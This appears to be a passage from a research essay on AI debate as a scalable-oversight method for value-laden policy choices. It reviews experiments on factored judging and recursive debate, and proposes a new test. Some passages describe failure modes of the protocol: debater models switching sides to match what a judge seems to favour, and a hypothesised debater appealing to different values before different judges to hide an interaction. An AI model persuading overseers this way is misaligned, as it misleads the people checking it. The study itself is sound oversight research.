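In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss an extreme form of this, in which several coherent moral views can support opposite positions on very divisive issues such as abortion or immigration. Their prototype chatbot, CONSIDER, gives one person a well-argued opposing view. It is supposed to help people understand their own values, and success doesn't require them to change their minds or move towards the middle.

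In a disagreement of this kind, "the honest debater wins" could mean that she correctly predicts what a particular judge would decide after considering the whole case. Training could reward that, but the verdict would then depend on the judge. It could also mean that she correctly states which values lead to which package, since adding up the groups' points favours one package and giving each group one vote favours another. A judge could check such a claim without sharing any of the values. The council would then know what it was choosing between, and would still make the choice itself.

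### How researchers allow for human error

Most debate research treats error as the problem with human judges. UK AISI describes the aim of scalable oversight as turning hard problems into easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. Splitting a value question into smaller ones doesn't always make it easier to judge, because the split may remove information the judge needs.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes "good human input", meaning that systematic error is limited both in people's judgments compared with reality and in the AI system that simulates those people compared with them. Random errors should cancel out during training. Developers could test human judges in fields such as mathematics, where they know the right answers, but good results there might not carry over to other fields. Where they don't know the answers, they could at least look for familiar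 biases. The team expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

Both parts make sense for questions about AI research, the only questions the sketch covers. For values, it is unclear what "compared with reality" would mean. One could compare a value judgment with what the same person would decide after considering the whole case, but finding that out would take the effort that debate is meant to save.

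The sketch also compares debate with an ideal process that develops every argument and counterargument and has a judge evaluate each path through the tree. If each judge still sees only one path, this process would repeat any mistakes that come from missing context, and so would a debate that imitated it perfectly.

Later protocols are designed to tolerate some systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to that fraction of questions. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any such set of errors. To keep Bob consistent, the protocol saves a copy of him at the start, which decides which answers to replace.

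The result depends heavily on which questions ε is a share of. In the town, Alice's claim that the street closure and bus line are best rests on 21 leaf questions. If ε is a share of those, Bob can change one answer once ε reaches about 5%, and one is enough to defeat her. If ε is a share of all the questions people normally face, he could probably change all 21 answers, because they are such a tiny part of the total. The post also warns that debaters may ask strange questions on which people are much less reliable than usual. A question about a two-point loss with no context would be an example.

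A reader asked how to measure ε by experiment when many questions have no known answer. One suggestion was to put more effort into some questions, for instance by giving a team of experts more time, and see how often their answers differ from ordinary ones. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. The first method could work for value questions if the experts received more context as well as more time. But the answers might then differ because of context or values, so it would be wrong to count every difference as an error.

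*Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, also treats evaluators' biases as a source of systematic error in scalable oversight. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that correct research could lead to overconfident safety assessments if people combine the results badly. It argues that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. All this work is useful when a question has a right answer that people miss, but an unbiased judge would still need to know what other burdens the residents bear.

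### Debating the facts and leaving the weighing to people

A council could use debate only for facts, to avoid asking an oracle about values. AI systems would argue about how each package would affect traffic, noise and shop takings, and the council would decide what to do. We have found no detailed proposal for using debate this way in policy. The safety case sketch comes closest, since it leaves value judgments out of the debate.

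This division of labour has several advantages. Debaters wouldn't have to pretend that the judge's values were facts, and the people who weighed the groups' interests could answer for their decision. Splitting might also improve the factual judgments. *Human decision processes are not well factored* argues that people's values and beliefs are tangled together, so they resist evidence that threatens what they care about. The essay relies on everyday examples and doesn't report experiments, but the tendency is familiar. A judge who hears only a dispute about bus journey times, without knowing which plan the answer would support, has less reason to favour one side.

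Facts are harder to separate from values than the proposal suggests. A resident's 2 points in the town's table already combine noise, convenience and perhaps pride in the town, even though they look factual. Debaters would have to report decibels, minutes and pounds to keep values out, and somebody would still have to decide what is worth measuring. If no one thinks existing burdens matter, nobody will ask the debaters who lives beside the depot.

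Judges also have to decide when the evidence is good enough to count a claim as true, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A council might accept a rough forecast of how many people will use a new bench, but want much better evidence before it closes a street that shops depend on. Debaters could report probabilities instead of verdicts and leave the council to make the value judgment about how much risk to take, though the council would then have more to weigh. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that in the most divisive disagreements, people also disagree about evidence and whose expertise to trust.

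The factual questions are still polycentric too, so debaters have to forecast the effects of whole packages. The town needs 21 forecasts, one for each group under each of the seven packages that change something. The council could consider those in an evening. Twenty measures would require more than three million forecasts, so somebody would have to choose a few packages for the council to see.

That choice already involves weighing. If an AI system drops every package that leaves shopkeepers worse off, it has given shopkeepers a veto, even if each forecast it reports is accurate. The council could ask for the best packages under several sets of weights, and let Bob propose others that the list unfairly leaves out. It would then have a manageable number of packages, but it would have to judge each one as a whole. If each councillor judged only one group's losses and the council added up their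 answers, councillors would again have to decide whether a two-point loss is acceptable.

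## What experiments on judging parts separately have found

Researchers can measure how well people judge one part of a question without seeing the rest, at least when the question has a known answer. Barnes and Christiano used their physics debates mainly to find better rules for debaters, while Ought tested the judges in an experiment it reported in January 2020.

### One step of an argument at a time

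The experiment used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument.

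Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. Some judges said how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and said how likely that made the main claim, which in effect checked the aggregator. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
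|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim did little better than chance, since rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Arguments helped, but splitting them into subclaims barely improved accuracy further. The last two rows represent 33 correct verdicts out of 51 and 34 out of 49, and Ought did not claim that the difference was significant.

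Even these figures probably overstate performance, because Ought chose each row's pass mark after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as possible while accepting few false ones. For the last row, the best rule was close to using the most sceptical judgment of each step. When Ought used the middle judgment instead, with a pass mark of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. People disagreed so widely about the same step that the verdict depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

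Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject a true claim. An argument with four steps, each with a 90% chance of passing, passes only about 66% of the time. Ought accepted this because it cared most about rejecting false claims.

### What the judges missed

To study the mistakes, Ought used a looser rule, under which 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Several mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations described the group as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could easily mean teenagers. The critic meant immature adults, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. But such clues can be scattered over a 5,000-character review, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters.

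Another false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims said that the critic emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated the flaw.

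In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. This is a bad sign for policy debates, though the comparison is ours. A judge who hears that closing the street is worth −4 and the bus line −3 also has to notice that there is no evidence about the two together. Ought proposed letting the opposing side make its own claims, which would at least allow Bob to point out that this evidence is missing.

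Some true claims failed because their support came from a whole passage. In one review, a paragraph describes the rudeness and bad luck that a film's heroine endures, including a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but a few short quotations could not convey that, because no single sentence gives much evidence of whether the film is good.

Ought reported other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims knowing what the experiment was for, and they chose claims that suited arguments with subclaims. Judges who checked whether subclaims supported the main claim could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for judges who saw only quotations. Some people judged several steps of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgments from people who said it had affected them.

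The experiment had no group of ordinary judges who read the whole review, which is its main limitation for our question. The experts who read it supplied the correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy the judges lost by seeing only one step.

Evans (2020) announced the results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai replied that they did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had planned. The only later entries on Ought's list of the project's outputs are a software library and a tutorial from September 2022, both for building programs out of many small language-model tasks.

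### Ten minutes each

The same list includes relay programming, an experiment from late 2018 that divided work by time. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that one person might have solved alone in 20 to 90 minutes. Each had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone new. Altogether, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

Forty-one people worked on one puzzle in turn without solving it, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One player remembered being most useful when there was a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. At other times, the player had to spend all ten minutes reading roughly ten pages of notes.

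The organisers made no careful comparison with people working alone, and they thought practice might have helped. The players could also read everything earlier players had written, unlike the judge in a sub-debate. Still, the relay suggests that a task is easier to split when its parts don't depend on each other. A test for primes is useful whatever the rest of the program does, but finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code. Questions about how two policy measures affect each other are more like finding a bug.

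### When splitting improves an estimate

Splitting has a better record when people estimate numbers. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly assigned 151 people to answer a question either directly or in parts. Those who answered in parts made better judgments, especially on problems they knew little about. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that people should supply the estimates and a computer should combine them, much as an aggregator does.

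Later work found that the benefit depends on the problem. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied splitting an estimate into several smaller ones that people then multiply together. In their reanalysis of two published studies, splitting improved accuracy on nine problems where the true value was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six other problems. In their new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems, and splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain values.

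An invented example shows why this might be. Few people could guess how much a town's bus line will take in fares each day. It is easier to estimate that the centre has 10,000 visitors a day, that 10% of them will come by bus and that each will pay £2, which makes £2,000. But if somebody already has a good idea of the total, splitting it into parts may only add errors. Three estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is about 73% too high.

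The fare calculation also has an indisputable aggregator, because the takings are by definition visitors times share times fare. This formula works even when the parts interact, as long as somebody asks for the right share. If closing the street would raise the share of visitors who come by bus to 40%, multiplying with that share gives the correct takings of £8,000. A person who estimates the share without knowing about the closure could be right about the town today and still produce a total that is a quarter of the correct figure.

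These studies are good evidence for splitting some of the factual questions in a policy debate into parts. They are much weaker evidence for splitting the question of whether a package is worth adopting, because there is no formula, true by definition, for calculating a package's value from noise, fares and journey times.

### Training AI systems to debate recursively

Language models can also gain from splitting a problem into steps, but mistakes add up as the number of steps grows. In an early test on EleutherAI's blog, GPT-3 evaluated arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. On the simplest expressions, it was right 66% of the time when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of brackets, those figures fell to 17% and 2%. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but any method that needs every step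 to be right has the same weakness. Arithmetic also has parts that a model can evaluate separately, which may not be true of policy questions whose parts interact.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tests recursive debate more directly. Guan and Hou trained language models with a version of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice claimed that one answer was correct, and Bob estimated how likely her subclaims were to be true. At the bottom of the recursion, a stronger AI model replaced the human judge and checked the last claim several times.

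Both debaters started as copies of a small model with one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Guan and Hou updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth, since under the theory, Bob should adapt faster. They scored Bob by the squared gap between his estimate and the truth. For example, an estimate of 70% for a true subclaim gives a penalty of 0.09, and always estimating 50% gives a penalty of 0.25.

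Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far her behaviour had moved from the original model's hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate, Alice's first subclaim didn't properly represent her main claim, and her second had no direct connection to the first. Bob's estimates stayed near 50% throughout that debate.

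Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. They argue that rewards can favour honesty in theory without giving the models a signal they can learn from, and that the failure was not simply due to the models' size. The claim about size needs stronger evidence, because all the models were very small by 2026 standards and Guan and Hou list size among the likely causes. The debates were also shallow, and nobody rewarded Alice for splitting a claim well.

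The experiment also didn't have Bob give a probability for every combination of answers, which is the part of the theoretical protocol that matters most for interactions. He gave a separate probability for each subclaim instead. Even if the experiment had succeeded, we would have learned little about choices that depend on one another. The published results describe how training went, not how often the debates reached the right answer.

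### Debates about values

Several recent experiments have applied AI systems to questions of value. None splits a question into sub-debates, but they reveal problems that would also arise within a sub-debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate each other on moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Before the debates, they asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145 of the original 300.

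All four models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the models may also have won more often with those answers because the judge already tended to agree with them. In one format, the judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters and with the sides swapped, and on average gave the same answer 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues think the judge's starting views played a substantial role.

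Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a model as someone likely to disagree with it, and let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed to favour. We are extrapolating, but this could do more damage in a recursive debate with a different judge for each leaf question. Alice could defend the street closure to one judge as a matter of fairness and the car park to another as a matter of individual freedom. Each judge might find her convincing without knowing that she had appealed to different values elsewhere.

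When the debaters took turns, the judge also favoured the second speaker by more than chance could explain in five of the six pairings.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found that order had larger effects among models that had to reach a verdict together. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and picked the ones that had most divided readers. Three models assigned blame in up to four rounds, with no separate judge. They answered either at the same time or in turn, with each model seeing the answers of those before it.

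When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the disputes. First-round agreement rose to nearly 90% when Claude answered first and fell to about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 rarely revised its first verdict, doing so in at most 3.1% of disputes. But when it could see another model's answer before giving its own, it was the most likely of the three models to conform. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so the totals are more reliable than the verdict on any single dispute.

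This complicates our earlier suggestion to test whether an order is unsafe by running the sub-debates in two different orders. With AI judges, the verdicts might differ only because one model copied another. Developers would first need to run the same test on measures that don't interact, to see how much order alone changes the verdicts.

Splitting a question by value, with one sub-debate about fairness and another about safety, may also be difficult. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 human debates from Chinese competitions with AI debates on the same topics, classifying each argument by ten broad values, including security, tradition and care for others. The human debates drew on 4.9 of these values on average and the AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6. The difference was clearest within single speeches, where the AI systems appealed to more values at once.

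In the same study, 120 members of university debating teams rated the debates without knowing who had produced them. They rated GPT-5.4 slightly above the human debaters for making its values clear, at 6.0 against 5.8 out of 7. But when asked which of two debates kept to a more focused set of values, they chose the human debate in 74% of the comparisons that included one.

A wider range of values isn't a fault in itself, as the study points out, and it might raise a concern everyone else had missed. But it could lead to double counting in separate sub-debates. If Alice appeals to safety in the sub-debates about noise, parking and buses, three judges may each credit her for the same benefit.

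### An experiment with known interactions

None of these experiments tested recursive debate on a policy question where the researchers knew how the parts interacted. Such a test seems feasible, because researchers can invent both the policy and the answer. They could give the debaters a folder of short documents about a fictional town, such as traffic counts and shop accounts, that together imply a table like ours. The judges would see only the passages that the debaters quoted, not the table.

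The strength of the interactions should be adjustable. In the formula for the town's total, this takes one extra number, λ, which multiplies every interaction term:

V = −4c − 3b + 2p + λ(13cb + 5cp − bp − 8cbp)

The measures don't interact when λ is 0, and the formula gives the original table when λ is 1. The interaction terms don't affect judges who consider each measure alone, so these judges approve only the car park at every value of λ.

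| λ | Best package | Its total | Total if judges consider each measure alone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | P | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | C and B | 2.75 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | C and B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | C and B | 12.5 | 2 | 10.5 |

Judging the parts separately therefore loses no points until λ passes 9/13, or about 0.69, after which the loss grows steadily. The experiment can test this prediction. Researchers should count the points lost as well as the wrong verdicts, because a mistake that loses very few points when λ is 0.75 loses many when λ is 1.5.

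Some judges would hear about one measure, some would compare two complete packages for one group, and some would follow a debate about the whole plan. All should read the same amount of text. Otherwise, as in Ought's experiment, a difference in their judgments might only show that some judges had more information.

Alice would earn money if the town built only the car park, and Bob would earn money if it chose the best package. Alice could leave things out but not say anything false, so she could succeed only by hiding the interaction. In a comparison group, Alice would also earn money for the best package. If judges who consider one measure at a time did just as badly in that group, the cause would be judging the measures separately rather than Alice's dishonesty.

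To test the most obvious remedy for a missing interaction, the rules could also let Bob object, in half the debates, that two measures have a different value together than separately. The judge would rule on that objection. In the other half, Bob would have to stay within the sub-debate Alice had set up. Some pairs of debaters should also receive folders without the crucial document, to see how often a debate ends in confident agreement when neither side knows about the interaction.

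Judges will bring their own views about streets and buses, and the results of Carro and colleagues suggest that those views could affect verdicts far more than the debate does. Researchers could reduce this problem by inventing some towns where, contrary to common sense, a bus line makes closing the street worse. They should also vary who speaks first.

If judges of single measures choose the best package half the time and judges of whole plans choose it 70% of the time, the experiment would need only about 93 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Testing every combination of rules and values of λ would take many more verdicts, so it would make sense to start with λ at 0 and 1.

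Another version could let judges use their own values. Each judge would study the whole folder and rank all eight packages, and separate judges with similar rankings would then decide the parts. Researchers could check whether these judges would have wanted the resulting package. There would be no table showing the right package, but a verdict that all of them had ranked near the bottom would clearly be a failure.

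Judges who see the whole plan should easily do better when it has only three measures. Six measures would give 64 packages, 15 pairs and 20 triples, which is too much for most people to hold in mind. Splitting the plan might then start to help, as splitting did with the hardest estimates that MacGregor and Armstrong studied. Researchers could vary both the number of measures and the strength of the interactions to find out when judging the whole becomes less accurate than judging the parts.
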